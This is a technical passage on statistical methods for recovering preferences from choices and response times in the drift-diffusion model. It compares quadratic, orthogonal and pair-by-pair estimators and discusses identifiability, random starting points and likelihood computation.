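The link to maximum likelihood also holds with many pairs. In the basic DDM, a trial's quadratic loss equals its negative log-likelihood divided by b², for any drift and up to terms that do not depend on the drift. Minimising the loss therefore gives the maximum-likelihood estimate of w for any drift function, provided b is known and the same on every trial. If the drift is linear, the maximum-likelihood estimate of w/b is the same for every value of b.

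The joint density of choice and decision time contains an infinite series, but the whole series is in φ(t), the density at zero drift. This factor does not depend on the preference parameter, so it drops out of the maximisation. In the slides presenting their paper, Sawarni and colleagues nevertheless call the likelihood of response times "not tractable" because of the series. The series does cause difficulty when the starting point is random, which a later section covers.

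### How fast the estimate improves

With many features or a continuous stream of trials, an analyst may prefer stochastic gradient descent to solving the equations. This method starts from a guess w₀ and adjusts it after each trial:

w ← w − (λ/b)·(t·(x·w)/b − z)·x.

The expression in the large brackets is the surplus of choices that the current guess predicts for a trial of length t, minus the actual choice. (The theorem as printed omits the division by b inside the brackets, but its proof includes it.) Echenique and colleagues set the step size λ to 1/(8D²), where D is the greatest possible length of x. The final estimate is the average of all the guesses, because the noise in each trial keeps shifting the current guess.

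After n trials with d features, the expected squared error of the estimated drift, averaged over pairs, is at most

8/(n+1) · √(1 + b²D²|w|²) · (d/b² + 2D²|w₀ − w|²).

The error therefore falls in proportion to 1/n. With two features, b = D = |w| = 1 and a starting guess of zero, the bound is about 45/n, so the typical drift error after 1,000 trials is at most 0.21. This bound is conservative. In the same setting, Fisher information gives a large-sample error of at most 2.6/n for the exact solution, about one-seventeenth of the bound.

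Unusually, the bound does not depend on the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix E[xx′]. That eigenvalue is small when the pairs hardly vary in some direction. Suppose every extra dollar in an experiment comes with almost exactly ten extra days of waiting. The data then determine the combined value of a dollar and ten days, but are little help in estimating either value separately. Standard results for gradient descent give an error bound proportional to d/n divided by the smallest eigenvalue, which is too large to be useful when that eigenvalue is close to zero. When it is exactly zero, the standard rate slows to d/√n.

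Echenique and colleagues avoid this for two reasons. First, they measure the error in the drift, x·w, rather than in w. Errors in poorly tested directions barely change the drift, because x hardly varies in those directions. Second, the noise in the gradient is small in every direction in which the loss is nearly flat, as required by the theorem by Francis Bach and Eric Moulines that their proof uses. This condition always holds in the basic DDM, because the covariance matrix of the noise is exactly proportional to the curvature matrix of the loss.

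The guarantee therefore covers predictions for similar pairs but not necessarily the weights. An analyst in the dollars-and-days experiment could predict choices well without knowing how much money makes up for each extra day of waiting.

The bound on the error in the estimated drift also limits how often the estimate gets the preferred option wrong. The estimate has the wrong sign only if its error is at least as large as the magnitude of the true drift. If the mean squared error is 0.01, errors of 0.5 or more can affect at most 0.01/0.5² = 4% of pairs. The estimate can therefore get the preferred option wrong for at most 4% of pairs, plus the share of pairs whose true drift has a magnitude below 0.5.

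### Nonlinear drift

The loss also works when the drift g is a nonlinear function of the features, such as the output of a neural network. The loss may then have several local minima, and no formula gives the best one.

For this case Echenique and colleagues bound how much worse a fitted model can be on new data than on the data used to fit it. The bound depends on the Rademacher complexity of the drift functions, which measures how well they can match random labels of +1 and −1 on the same pairs. A class that fits random labels well can also fit noise. If no drift exceeds K in size, the expected gap is at most

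2·(1/b + C·K·log n) × the Rademacher complexity,

where C is a constant. The factor log n comes from the slowest response. The loss multiplies g² by t, so a single very long time can have a large effect, and the longest of n decision times grows roughly like log n. The proof bounds it with the driftless case, because any drift makes long decision times less likely.

If the drift is a smooth function of a weighted sum of both options' features, the complexity falls like 1/√n, so the bound falls like log(n)/√n. A further lemma converts this bound into one on the squared error of the drift. The log(n)/√n rate is much slower than 1/n. At 10,000 trials, log(n)/√n is 0.09 and 1/n is 0.0001. The slower rate comes at least partly from the generality of the proof, because linear drift is a special case of this class and the loss achieves 1/n for it.

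### Regressing ratios pair by pair

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* also assumes linear utility, but computes Σz/Σt separately for each pair before pooling the pairs. It then regresses these ratios on the features by ordinary least squares, counting each pair as many times as it appeared. For the four trials above, this gives (1.30, −0.57), close to the solution of the normal equations.

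The method depends on repeating each pair. If trials 1 and 2 had shown slightly different pairs, their ratios would have entered the regression separately, as 1 and 2, and the estimate would have moved to about (1.43, −0.63). The solution of the normal equations would hardly have changed. Each pair's ratio is biased upward, by about 14% near indifference with five repeats and 3% with twenty. Adding pairs does not reduce this bias, because every new pair has the same bias. With the normal equations, the bias shrinks as the total number of trials grows.

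The paper's theory therefore keeps the set of pairs fixed and lets the number of repeats n grow. Let y be the feature difference for any comparison of interest, such as two products. The variance of the estimated ratio for y is then at most about

y′·(m_min·Σ xx′)⁻¹·y / (n·b²),

where the sum runs over the distinct pairs and m_min is the mean decision time of the fastest one. For the choice-only estimate, the corresponding formula replaces m_min with b² times the variance of the choice, separately for each pair. Because of m_min, one very easy pair weakens the bound for all the others.

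The paper tests this in simulations. For each combination of boundary and preference strength, it generates 100 random problems, simulates each one 100 times with 50 questions per run, and records how often the estimate picks the wrong option as the best. As preferences become stronger, the choice-only estimate first improves, because the best option stands out more, and then gets worse, because the same option in a pair is chosen nearly every time. The estimate that also uses decision times is better throughout, especially when preferences are strong.

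### A loss that tolerates a badly estimated mean time

Sawarni and colleagues replace the division with a fitted function for the mean decision time. With b = 1, the mean choice equals v·m, where m is the pair's mean time. If m̂ is an estimate of that time from the features, a natural loss is the average of

(z − m̂·v)².

Its weakness is that errors in m̂ pass directly into the estimated drift. If m̂ is 10% too high, the estimate is 9% too low. The mean time is also hard to fit because it is a nonlinear function of the features even when the drift is linear.

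Their solution adds a correction that uses the observed time t and a rough first estimate of the drift, ṽ:

(z − (t − m̂)·ṽ − m̂·v)².

If m̂ is too high, then t − m̂ is negative on average, and the correction adds back roughly what the error removed. For a single pair with unlimited data, the remaining error in the drift is

(ṽ − v)·(1 − m/m̂),

where v is now the true drift. The error is a product, so it vanishes if either first-stage estimate is exact and is small if both are roughly right. Suppose the true drift is 1, m̂ is 10% too high and ṽ is 20% too high. The simple loss gives a drift of 0.91, while the corrected loss gives 1.018.

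This property is called Neyman orthogonality. The quantities m̂ and ṽ are nuisances, meaning that the analyst needs them only to estimate v. A loss is Neyman-orthogonal if, at the true values, small errors in the nuisances have no first-order effect on its slope with respect to the parameter of interest, which here is v.

In the first stage, the analyst estimates ṽ by logistic regression on the choices, and either fits m̂ to the response times or sets m̂ = tanh(ṽ)/ṽ. The second stage minimises the corrected loss on different trials, so that the same noise does not affect both stages. Cross-fitting rotates the parts of the dataset between the two stages. If b is unknown, the analyst can replace ṽ in the loss with a fitted mean choice divided by m̂, and the procedure then recovers v/b.

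For linear drift, the variance theorem gives the precision of the result. With b = 1, n times the covariance matrix of the estimated weights approaches

E[m²·xx′]⁻¹ · E[m³·xx′] · E[m²·xx′]⁻¹.

This formula leaves out the first-stage errors, which have no effect in the limit if both shrink faster than n^(−1/4). With 10,000 trials, n^(−1/4) is 0.1, while an ordinary parametric estimate has errors of order n^(−1/2), or 0.01. The variance is never larger than that of the choice-only estimate.

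For nonlinear drift, Sawarni and colleagues bound the squared error of the fitted drift by two terms, one that depends on how closely the second stage minimises its loss and one that depends only at higher order on the first-stage errors. In their finite-sample results for flexible models, they cap very long response times because the proof needs a bounded loss. This adds a bias that shrinks as the cap rises.

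#### Results on synthetic data

Sawarni and colleagues first test the method on linear drift. They draw options with 5 or 10 features at random from the unit sphere, simulate choices and response times from the DDM, and vary the length of the true weight vector, averaging the error over 10 datasets for each length. They compare the orthogonal loss with the uncorrected loss and logistic regression. The orthogonal loss has the smallest error throughout, and the error of logistic regression grows rapidly as the weight vector gets longer.

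In a second experiment, the true drift comes from a random three-layer neural network with 10 inputs. The analyst sees 2,000 pairs and does not know the boundary. The table shows results for three of the eleven boundaries. Regret is the reward lost on 2,000 new pairs when the fitted model makes the choices.

| Boundary b | Squared error: choices only | Uncorrected loss | Orthogonal loss | Regret: choices only | Uncorrected loss | Orthogonal loss |
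|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13.1 | 10.3 | 9.3 | 0.298 | 0.254 | 0.254 |
| 1.5 | 18.4 | 12.3 | 9.8 | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.312 |
| 2.5 | 20.2 | 13.2 | 10.1 | 0.376 | 0.317 | 0.309 |

The orthogonal loss reduces the squared error of the choice-only fit by 29% at the lowest boundary and by 50% at the highest. The gain grows with the boundary because more cautious people choose more consistently, which leaves less information in their choices. Regret falls less, by 15% and 18%, because it depends only on picking the better option, and choices alone already show that fairly well.

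The correction mainly improves the estimate of the drift's size. It lowers the squared error at all eleven boundaries, but the two losses that use response times have almost the same regret, and the uncorrected loss has slightly lower regret at boundaries of 0.5 and 0.9.

### Which method is most precise

Sawarni and colleagues compare their loss with logistic regression and the uncorrected loss, but not with the quadratic loss. The formulas allow a direct comparison for linear drift. In large samples, all three methods that use the ratio solve an equation of the form

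Σ h·x·(z − t·x·u) = 0,

where h is a weight that depends on the pair. The quadratic loss sets h = 1. The orthogonal loss sets h to the pair's mean time, so it counts slow pairs more heavily. The pair-by-pair regression sets h to 1 divided by the mean time, so it counts fast pairs more heavily.

The best weight for a pair is the sensitivity of the term in brackets to a change in the ratio, divided by the variance of that term. The sensitivity is the mean time. In the basic DDM with b = 1, the variance is also the mean time, so the best weight is the same for every pair. The quadratic loss uses these equal weights, and its information per trial is E[T·xx′], the many-pair version of the Fisher information for one pair. Because the quadratic loss is the likelihood, no other well-behaved estimator, including the one based on the orthogonal loss, can have a smaller variance in large samples. The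 orthogonal loss matches this variance only in special cases, such as when all pairs have the same mean time.

To illustrate the size of the differences, let b = 1 and w = (3, −3), and suppose a person repeatedly sees three pairs with feature differences (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The drifts are 3, −3 and 0. The analyst wants to estimate the drift for the tied pair, (1, 1), and for a new pair, (1, −1), whose true drift is 6. The table gives the large-sample variance of each estimate, multiplied by the number of repeats per pair. In the last two columns, the recorded times include irrelevant variation with mean zero and a standard deviation of half a second.

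| Method | Weight h | Tied pair | New pair | Tied pair, noisy times | New pair, noisy times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | n/a | 1.00 | 203 | 1.00 | 203 |
| Pair-by-pair regression | 1/mean time | 1.11 | 6.0 | 5.66 | 46.9 |
| Quadratic loss | 1 | 0.86 | 6.0 | 1.69 | 46.9 |
| Orthogonal loss | mean time | 0.91 | 6.0 | 1.03 | 46.9 |

With clean response times, the quadratic loss is the most precise method for the tied pair, and all three methods that use response times are about 34 times as precise as choices alone for the new pair. The pair-by-pair regression is less precise than choices alone for the tied pair, so using response times can reduce precision when the weights are poor, although no such case appeared in the bandit paper's simulations.

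The ranking of the losses for the tied pair changes when the response times are noisy. An error in t changes the term in brackets by the error times the ratio, so it has the largest effect on pairs with strong preferences, which also have the fastest responses. The orthogonal loss gives those pairs less weight and now has a much smaller variance than the quadratic loss, which is the clearest reason to choose it. The quadratic loss is the most precise only if response times vary as the basic DDM predicts, and human response times probably contain other variation.

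An analyst can get the same benefit more simply by multiplying each trial's quadratic loss by a weight h that depends on the pair. The excess-loss formula then has h·m in place of m, so the minimum stays at the true ratio for any positive weights. Choosing the weights requires an estimate of how noisy each pair is, but no first estimate of the drift.

A second reason to choose the orthogonal loss is its theory for flexible models. For some classes of functions, Sawarni and colleagues obtain a squared error of order log(n)/n plus the first-stage terms, while Echenique and colleagues prove a rate of log(n)/√n for the quadratic loss. When drift is linear and the response times are reasonably clean, however, the normal equations are simpler and more precise.

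## What choices and response times can identify

A parameter is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its value. The quadratic loss recovers the true choice-to-time ratios, but different drifts, boundaries and weights can produce the same ratios. To recover the parameters, an analyst needs a fixed unit of evidence, a boundary that is the same for every pair, pairs that vary in enough ways, and comparisons that connect the options. Any of these can be missing even if the person follows the basic DDM exactly and the data are unlimited. The analyst must also know the non-decision time, and the starting point must average zero. Later sections examine these two requirements.

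### The unit of evidence

Let s be the size of the noise, so that the evidence after t seconds is v·t + s·B(t). Doubling v, b and s makes every path twice as tall and puts the boundaries twice as far away, so each path still reaches the same boundary at the same moment. No amount of data can therefore distinguish a person with v = 0.8, b = 1.5 and s = 1 from one with v = 1.6, b = 3 and s = 2.

The data do determine two combinations of the three parameters. One is the choice-to-time ratio, r. The noise averages zero at the moment of choice whatever its size, so at every noise level

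r = E[z]/E[T] = v/b.

The other comes from the choices alone. If P is the probability of choosing the first option, half the log-odds is

q = ½·log(P/(1 − P)) = bv/s².

Together they give the size of the drift and of the boundary relative to the noise:

|v|/s = √(r·q) and b/s = √(q/r).

The drift has the same sign as r. In the running example, r = 0.533 and q = 1.2, so v/s = 0.8 and b/s = 1.5. With s = 1, these are the drift and the boundary. Psychologists have often set s = 0.1, which gives a drift of 0.08 and a boundary of 0.15 for the same data. Berlinghieri and colleagues use s = √2, which gives 1.13 and 2.12. Readers can compare drifts from different publications only after converting them to the same noise level.

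### Recovering the drift and the boundary separately

Fudenberg and colleagues prove that, for a pair with nonzero drift and fixed noise, only one combination of drift and boundary can produce a given joint distribution of choices and response times, even if the boundary changes during the decision. They compute a "revealed drift" from the mean decision time and a measure of how lopsided the choices are. When the boundary is constant, the revealed drift equals √(r·q).

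The 2019 working version of their paper also contains a units error. The theorem's formulas for the drift and the boundary both divide by 2, but the section on estimation omits the 2 from each, which makes both estimates √2 times too large. They would be correct for noise of √2, but the paper tests them against simulated paths with unit noise.

The mean choice and mean response time are not enough to test whether a person follows the DDM, because any mean time, combined with any mean choice other than −1, 0 and 1, yields some drift and boundary. Fudenberg and colleagues therefore test the model by comparing the whole distribution of response times with the distribution that the revealed drift and boundary imply.

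Echenique and colleagues point out that, with many pairs and linear drift, the quadratic loss estimates w/b and logistic regression estimates bw, so the two estimates together give both w and b. In the money experiment, a person with weights of 0.5 per dollar and −0.04 per day and a boundary of 1.5 has w/b = (0.333, −0.027) and bw = (0.75, −0.06). Each entry of bw is b² = 2.25 times the matching entry of w/b. If the ratio of the two estimates for dollars differs clearly from the ratio for days, some assumption of the model is false.

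The calculation fails when a person is indifferent or always chooses the same option. At indifference, q and r are both zero, so q/r is undefined, but the mean time equals b², so its square root gives the boundary. When the choices are unanimous, q is infinite, and the mean time depends almost entirely on the ratio b/v, so it is little help in separating the two. For example, a person with b = 1 and v = 2 takes 0.48 seconds on average, and one with b = 2 and v = 4 takes 0.50. Both choose the first option at least 98% of the time. The standard deviations of their times differ more, at 0.32 and 0.18 seconds. An analyst could use that difference, but only if nothing except the decision process makes the times vary.

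The scaled weights w/b are enough to rank the options, predict the person's usual choice and find the trade-offs between features. Sawarni and colleagues argue that a scaled reward is also enough for standard machine-learning tasks based on human feedback. Predicting choice probabilities and response times also requires b, because people with the same w/b can differ in both.

| Boundary b | Drift v | Ratio v/b | Share choosing first option | Mean time (seconds) |
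|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.533 | 64.6% | 0.55 |
| 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.533 | 91.7% | 1.56 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 0.533 | 99.99% | 1.87 |

The first option is the best single prediction for all three people, but it is wrong about one time in three for the first person and almost never for the third. In their study of the money experiment, Echenique and colleagues predicted choices from w/b alone. To predict response times, they chose the b that best reproduced each person's average time.

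### One boundary for every pair

An unknown boundary is harmless for ranking and trade-offs only if it is the same for every pair. If the person is more cautious about some pairs than others, the ratio for a pair x is v(x)/b(x), and a method that assumes one boundary will underestimate the strength of preference on the pairs with more caution relative to the others.

Suppose the person with weights of 0.5 per dollar and −0.04 per day sees two kinds of pairs. In one kind, the first option pays a dollar more after the same delay, so the drift is 0.5, and the boundary is 1. In the other kind, the first option pays the same amount ten days later, so the drift is −0.4, and the boundary is 2 because the person thinks harder about delays. The ratios of drift to boundary are 0.5 and −0.2. If the analyst assumes that b = 1 for both kinds, they infer a weight of −0.02 per day and a price of waiting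 of four cents a day instead of the true eight.

Using choices alone produces the opposite error. The extra caution makes the choices about delay more consistent, so bv is 0.5 for the first kind and −0.8 for the second. Logistic regression estimates the price of waiting at 16 cents a day. Computing √(r·q) separately for each pair gives the correct drifts, 0.5 and −0.4, but requires enough repetitions of every pair to estimate its choice probability.

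Psychologists justify assuming a common boundary across trials when the experimenter mixes easy and hard trials at random. The person then cannot know how cautious to be before the options appear, and adjusting afterward takes time and effort. Fudenberg and colleagues similarly assume that the person treats each decision as a random draw from a fixed environment. A common boundary is less plausible when the stakes are obvious at a glance or when important questions are grouped together. Some models do not assume a common boundary. *Characterizing the Manifest Probability Distributions of Three Latent Trait Models* (2019) describes a diffusion model for test questions, by Tuerlinckx and De Boeck, in which each question has its own distance between the boundaries.

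### Which parameter to hold fixed

Noise may also differ between pairs. An analyst needs to fix one parameter only once to set the unit of evidence, but Donkin, Brown and Heathcote (2009) found in *The overconstraint of response time models* that researchers had always fixed it in every experimental condition. When the conditions share a boundary, fixing the noise in one of them is enough. Fixing it in the others also assumes that the noise never changes, a psychological assumption that researchers had neither argued for nor tested.

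Donkin and colleagues tested it on data from a detection task with five levels of visual contrast. The fastest tenth of correct responses took 87 milliseconds longer at the lowest contrast than at the highest, whereas the usual shift is 30 milliseconds or less. The conventional diffusion model, which fixes the noise at 1 for every contrast, underpredicted the shift. They then fixed the noise at 1 for the highest contrast only and estimated it for the other four, obtaining 0.788 at the lowest. The Bayesian information criterion, a measure of misfit that penalises extra parameters, improved from 39,406 to 39,305.

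If noise differs between pairs but the boundary does not, the choice-to-time ratio is the safer measure of preference because it equals v/b at any noise level. The choice-only estimate depends on bv/s², so it would overstate the drift of a pair with noise of 0.788 by 61% relative to a pair with noise of 1.

In the basic DDM, however, choices and response times cannot identify which parameter differs. Responses to each pair identify only the ratios v/s and b/s, so lowering the noise by 21% has the same effect on the data as raising both the boundary and the drift by 27%. Suppose the first two rows of the table above describe one person's responses to two different pairs. If the noise is the same for both, the person's preference is half as strong and their caution half as great in the first row as in the second. If the boundary is the same, the two preferences are equally strong, and the evidence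 in the first row is twice as noisy. More trials with these pairs would not distinguish between these explanations.

A third comparison might show whether the noise or the boundary is constant across pairs. If the 91.7% pair is coffee against tea and the 64.6% pair is tea against water, the utility difference between coffee and water must be the sum of the other two differences. Coffee against water should then have a revealed drift of 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2 if the noise is constant, or a drift-to-boundary ratio of 0.533 + 0.533 = 1.07 if the boundary is constant. If both the boundary and the noise can vary, either prediction would hold only by coincidence.

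The convention is still used despite the criticism. *Divide-and-Conquer* (2026), which develops a faster method for fitting the DDM, sets the noise to 1 and describes researchers who let only the drift vary between conditions. The "drift" is then really v/s, which *Semantic influences on object detection* (2025) calls a signal-to-noise ratio. As a result, a person with noisier evidence appears to have weaker preferences.

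The choice of constant also affects comparisons between people. In *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models*, van Maanen and Miletić (2020) reanalysed an experiment that related people's decisions to how precisely they could reproduce a time interval. They used a race model, in which each option has its own total of evidence. When noise was held constant, people with better timing had higher thresholds. When the threshold was held constant, thresholds could not differ, and people with better timing accumulated evidence for the wrong answer more slowly. The two results are consistent because both describe the same relative quantities. Van Maanen and Miletić recommend stating the units. For example, the choice-to-time ratio measures drift in boundary distances per second.

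### Pairs that distinguish one set of weights from another

Even if the analyst knows the drift for every pair in the data, the weights w may remain unknown. If two values of w imply the same drift for every pair the person saw, they fit any set of choices and response times equally well.

The dollars-and-days experiment from the previous section becomes such a case if each extra dollar costs exactly ten days. Suppose it offers nine dollars today or ten in ten days, eight today or ten in twenty days, and seven today or ten in thirty days. The differences in features are (−1, −10), (−2, −20) and (−3, −30), so the drifts depend only on the weight of a dollar plus ten times the weight of a day. For the person with weights of 0.5 and −0.04, this sum is 0.1. The following weights all give the same sum:

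| Weight per dollar | Weight per day | Price of waiting per day | Drift for $7 today or $10 in 30 days | Drift for $9 today or $10 in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | none | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| 0.3 | −0.02 | 6.7 cents | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | −0.04 | 8 cents | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| 1.1 | −0.1 | 9.1 cents | −0.3 | 1.9 |

The data cannot rule out that the person is indifferent to waiting. Adding the pair in the last column resolves this ambiguity, because that pair changes the amount without changing the delay.

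For linear drift, the general condition concerns the matrix E[xx′], where x is again the difference in features. The mean squared difference between the drifts that w and another set of weights w̃ imply is

(w − w̃)′·E[xx′]·(w − w̃).

If the matrix has full rank, this is positive whenever the weights differ, and the data identify w (or w/b if the boundary is unknown). In the example, E[xx′] is a multiple of the matrix with rows (1, 10) and (10, 100), whose determinant is 1 × 100 − 10 × 10 = 0, so E[xx′] does not have full rank.

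Response times cannot make w identifiable under such a design. The quadratic loss weights xx′ by response time, the orthogonal loss of Sawarni and colleagues weights it by the square of the mean time, and logistic regression weights it by the variance of the choice. All these weights are positive, so the three matrices have full rank for exactly the same designs. But the weights can differ greatly in size. If b = 1 and the only pairs that separate dollars from days have a drift of 4, the variance of the choice is 0.0013 and the mean time is 0.25. Logistic regression then identifies w in theory but would need an enormous dataset.

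Full rank also depends on which features the model includes. If every delayed payment came after thirty days and only the immediate offer varied, the matrix for dollars and days would have full rank, but the analyst could estimate a weight per day only by assuming that each day matters equally. If the model also had a feature for "paid today", the analyst could not tell a dislike of each day from a dislike of any delay, because the options would differ by the same amount on each of these two features in every choice.

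#### The general conditions

In Proposition 1, Echenique and colleagues give the uniqueness condition for any model of the ratio, including nonlinear ones. If the true ratios are finite and some parameter value w* reproduces them, then w* is the only minimiser of the expected loss, provided every other value gives a different ratio with positive probability over the pairs. A difference that appears only in pairs the person never sees does not satisfy this condition. The result follows from the excess-loss formula in the previous section.

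Neural networks do not meet this condition, however varied the pairs are, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the list of weights but not the network's output. The data can still identify the drift for every pair, which is enough for prediction.

Lemma 1 adds a measure of distance. Suppose no drift exceeds K in size. The average squared error in the drift is then at most

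2·√(1 + b²K²) × the excess loss.

With b = K = 1 and an excess loss of 0.01, the typical error in the drift is at most 0.17. The lemma turns this into a bound on the error in w only if every change in w changes the drift by at least a comparable amount, on average over the pairs. For linear drift, this is the full-rank condition again. In the dollars-and-days design, the weights (0.1, 0) and (0.5, −0.04) imply identical drifts, so the lemma can bound the error in the drift but not in w.

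This is why the previous section's guarantee for gradient descent, which bounds only the error in the drift, holds without full rank. In directions that the data don't constrain, the starting guess determines the weights. Each update moves the weights by a multiple of x, so with b = 1 and a starting guess of zero, gradient descent in this design approaches weights of about 0.001 per dollar and +0.01 per day. These weights give the correct drift for every pair in the experiment, but they describe someone who enjoys waiting. They imply that the person would choose nine dollars today over ten dollars in thirty days 36% of the time, whereas the true figure is 80%.

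### Utilities without a zero point

Drifts depend only on differences in utility, so they leave an additive constant undetermined. A feature that is the same for every option also cancels out, so no data can reveal its weight. The estimates can show that a person prefers coffee to tea, but not whether they want either. To learn that, the experimenter has to include "neither" as an option. The online retailer example does this by offering a choice between buying and skipping, with the utility of skipping set to zero.

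If each option has its own utility, comparing the utilities of any two options also requires a chain of comparisons that links them. Wang and Zaman's polls paired mathematicians with mathematicians and films with films. The polls can show how much better the participants liked Gauss than l'Hôpital, and *Titanic* than *The Godfather*. They can't show whether the participants preferred Gauss or *Titanic*, because an analyst could add the same number to every film's utility without changing the fit. Each separate group of options has its own unknown constant of this kind.

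With unlimited data, a single pair that joins two groups is enough to place them on one scale. In a finite dataset, response times make such a link more useful. If participants choose Gauss over *Titanic* in all 20 trials and no other pair joins the groups, logistic regression puts the groups infinitely far apart, while the quadratic loss gives a finite distance. Shared features can also connect groups without a direct comparison, but only if the features are assumed to have the same weights in both groups. For example, an analyst could use prices to place snacks and films on one scale by assuming that a dollar matters equally for each.

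When the options are connected and the boundary b is common but unknown, choice-to-time ratios determine utilities up to an additive constant and a positive factor. Utility is then measured on an interval scale, like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. An analyst can say that the gap between coffee and tea is twice the gap between tea and water, but not that coffee is twice as good as tea. If b is known, the factor is also determined and utility can be expressed in units of the noise, but the additive constant is still undetermined.

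## Random starting points, maximum likelihood and the ratio

The basic DDM, in which evidence starts at zero on every trial, cannot produce errors that are faster than correct responses, although people often make them.

In 1968 the psychologist Donald Laming proposed an explanation. People may begin some trials closer to one response than to the other, and how much closer may vary from trial to trial. Laming used a random walk with discrete steps. Ratcliff and Rouder (1998), in *Modeling Response Times for Two-Choice Decisions*, brought the idea into the DDM after computers became fast enough to search the model's parameters thoroughly. They applied the model to experiments in which people judged, for example, whether a square of black and white pixels was bright or dark.

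The result is the extended DDM, in which the evidence after t seconds is

W(t) = ζ + v·t + B(t).

The starting point ζ (zeta) is a new random draw on each trial. It always lies between the boundaries and, in the usual version, averages zero. When ζ is positive, the person needs less evidence to choose the first option.

### How a random start produces fast errors

Suppose b = 1 and v = 1, so the first option is better, and the person starts at +0.5 on half the trials and at −0.5 on the other half. The table gives the results, with times in seconds.

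| Start | Share choosing first option | Mean time, first option | Mean time, second option | Mean time, all trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 96.8% | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.44 |
| −0.5 | 64.4% | 0.99 | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| Both | 80.6% | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

From either start, the person reaches the nearer boundary in 0.42 seconds on average and the farther one in 0.99. Of the errors (choices of the worse option), 92% started at −0.5, near that option's boundary, so most errors are quick. Correct choices are split more evenly between the two starts, so many of them are slow. On average, errors take 0.46 seconds and correct choices 0.65.

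The same starting points matter less when the boundaries are farther apart. At b = 2, errors are 17% faster than correct choices, compared with 28% at b = 1. This fits the observation that fast errors appear mainly when people hurry, since hurrying corresponds to a smaller b.

Ratcliff and Rouder combined the random start with variation in drift between trials, and this variation in drift produces slow errors. With both kinds of variation, errors can be slower than correct responses at intermediate accuracy and faster at very high accuracy, a pattern that some of their participants showed.

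### The likelihood of a trial with an unknown start

The analyst records the choice and the time but not the starting point, so the likelihood of a trial has to average over every starting point that could have led to it.

Girsanov's theorem again gives the effect of the drift. A path that starts at ζ and ends at bz has moved by bz − ζ, so the drift multiplies its likelihood by exp(v(bz − ζ) − v²t/2). Write π(ζ) for the density of the starting point and h(z, t; ζ) for the density with which a driftless path from ζ first reaches a boundary at time t, at the end that corresponds to choice z. The joint density of choice and time is then

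exp(bvz − v²t/2) · ∫ π(ζ)·exp(−vζ)·h(z, t; ζ) dζ,

where the integral runs from −b to b. For the first option,

h(+1, t; ζ) = (2πt³)^(−1/2) · Σ (4nb + b − ζ)·exp(−(4nb + b − ζ)²/(2t)),

where the π in front is the number and the sum runs over all whole numbers n, positive, negative and zero.

Echenique and colleagues give this density for the first option in Lemma 2 of *A General Framework*. In the printed lemma, v²/2t should be v²t/2 and 2nb should be 4nb. With 2nb, the terms of the sum would cancel in pairs whenever the starting point is zero, making the density zero.

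In the basic model every starting point ζ is zero, so exp(−vζ) equals 1 and the integral reduces to ½φ(t), which does not depend on the drift v. In the extended model the drift stays inside the integral, multiplied by the unknown starting point. A quick choice of the first option might come from a strong preference or from a start close to +b, and the analyst must know how often each starting point occurs to judge how likely each explanation is.

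The logarithm of the density is

b·v·z − v²t/2 + log ∫ π(ζ)·exp(−vζ)·h(z, t; ζ) dζ.

The first two terms are the quadratic loss multiplied by −b². The third depends on the drift and the distribution of starting points, and is missing from the quadratic loss. Minimising the loss is therefore no longer the same as maximising the likelihood.

### Is maximum likelihood intractable?

Echenique and colleagues conclude from Lemma 2 that maximum likelihood is intractable even for a simple distribution of starting points such as the uniform, but this is true only in the sense that the maximum has no formula. When the starting point is uniform, an analyst can integrate the series exactly, term by term. Each term is a normal curve in ζ times a linear function of ζ, so its integral can be written using the normal density and the normal distribution function. The analyst has to compute only enough terms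 to make the remainder negligible.

Finding the highest point of the likelihood need not be hard either. For one trial, the second derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to the drift is

−t + the variance of ζ among trials with the same choice and time.

If the start is uniform over a known range, this variance is never larger than t, because among trials that end at a given boundary after t seconds, the starts are at least as concentrated as a normal distribution with variance t. The log-likelihood is then concave in the drift. For a linear drift with known b, it is also concave in the weights, so any local maximum is a global maximum. Concavity can fail for other distributions of the start. With starts at +0.5 and −0.5 and b = 1, the log-likelihood of a first-option choice after 0.2 seconds is convex for drifts near 4.

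Psychologists fit similar models despite calling them "intractable". *Fitting the Ratcliff diffusion model* (2007) refers to "(partly) intractable integrals" when parameters vary between trials, and adds that users need some skill in numerical optimisation because there are no formulas for the estimates. The psychologist Philip Smith credits the software packages fast-dm, HDDM and DMAT with making the diffusion model easier to fit. Hartmann and Klauer (2026), in *Package ‘WienR’*, provide functions for the derivatives of the density of decision times, which an optimiser can use to adjust the parameters.

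When a model's likelihood is too slow to compute, researchers can train a neural network on simulated trials to approximate it. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide to such methods, does this for a DDM with boundaries that move closer together over time. *SequentialSamplingModels.jl* (2024), which describes software for simulating and evaluating models of response times, lists likelihood approximation networks among its planned additions.

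The computing time is moderate for a laboratory dataset. *Recovery-Directed Symbolic Distillation of Neural Likelihoods* (2026) refitted 3,988 trials from 14 participants with HSSM, a package for Bayesian estimation. Each participant had their own drift, boundary, starting point and non-decision time, but the starting point did not vary from trial to trial. The fit took 174 seconds with the exact likelihood and a median of 73 seconds with short formulas that imitate a neural network's approximation of it. Solving the normal equations is much faster, but the difference hardly matters to a researcher with one experiment to analyse.

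#### How well the fits recover the variation in starts

Numerical methods can estimate the drift well even when their estimates of how much the start varies are uncertain. In *Estimating across-trial variability parameters of the Diffusion Decision Model*, Boehm, Annis and colleagues (2018) simulated three datasets and invited experts to fit them with their preferred methods. Two of the datasets each represented one person with 1,000 trials at each of three difficulty levels. All the methods precisely estimated the main parameters, including the drift and the boundary. Their estimates of how much the start and the drift varied between trials were very uncertain, but improved when the experts restricted the plausible values in advance.

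Boehm and colleagues also cite an analysis by Yap and colleagues of 819 people who each judged whether 3,374 strings of letters were words, over two sessions. The estimated variation in starting points was consistent within a session, with a correlation of 0.81 between odd and even trials. Between sessions, the correlations for the three parameters that describe variation across trials were 0.39 to 0.50, compared with 0.65 to 0.74 for the main parameters.

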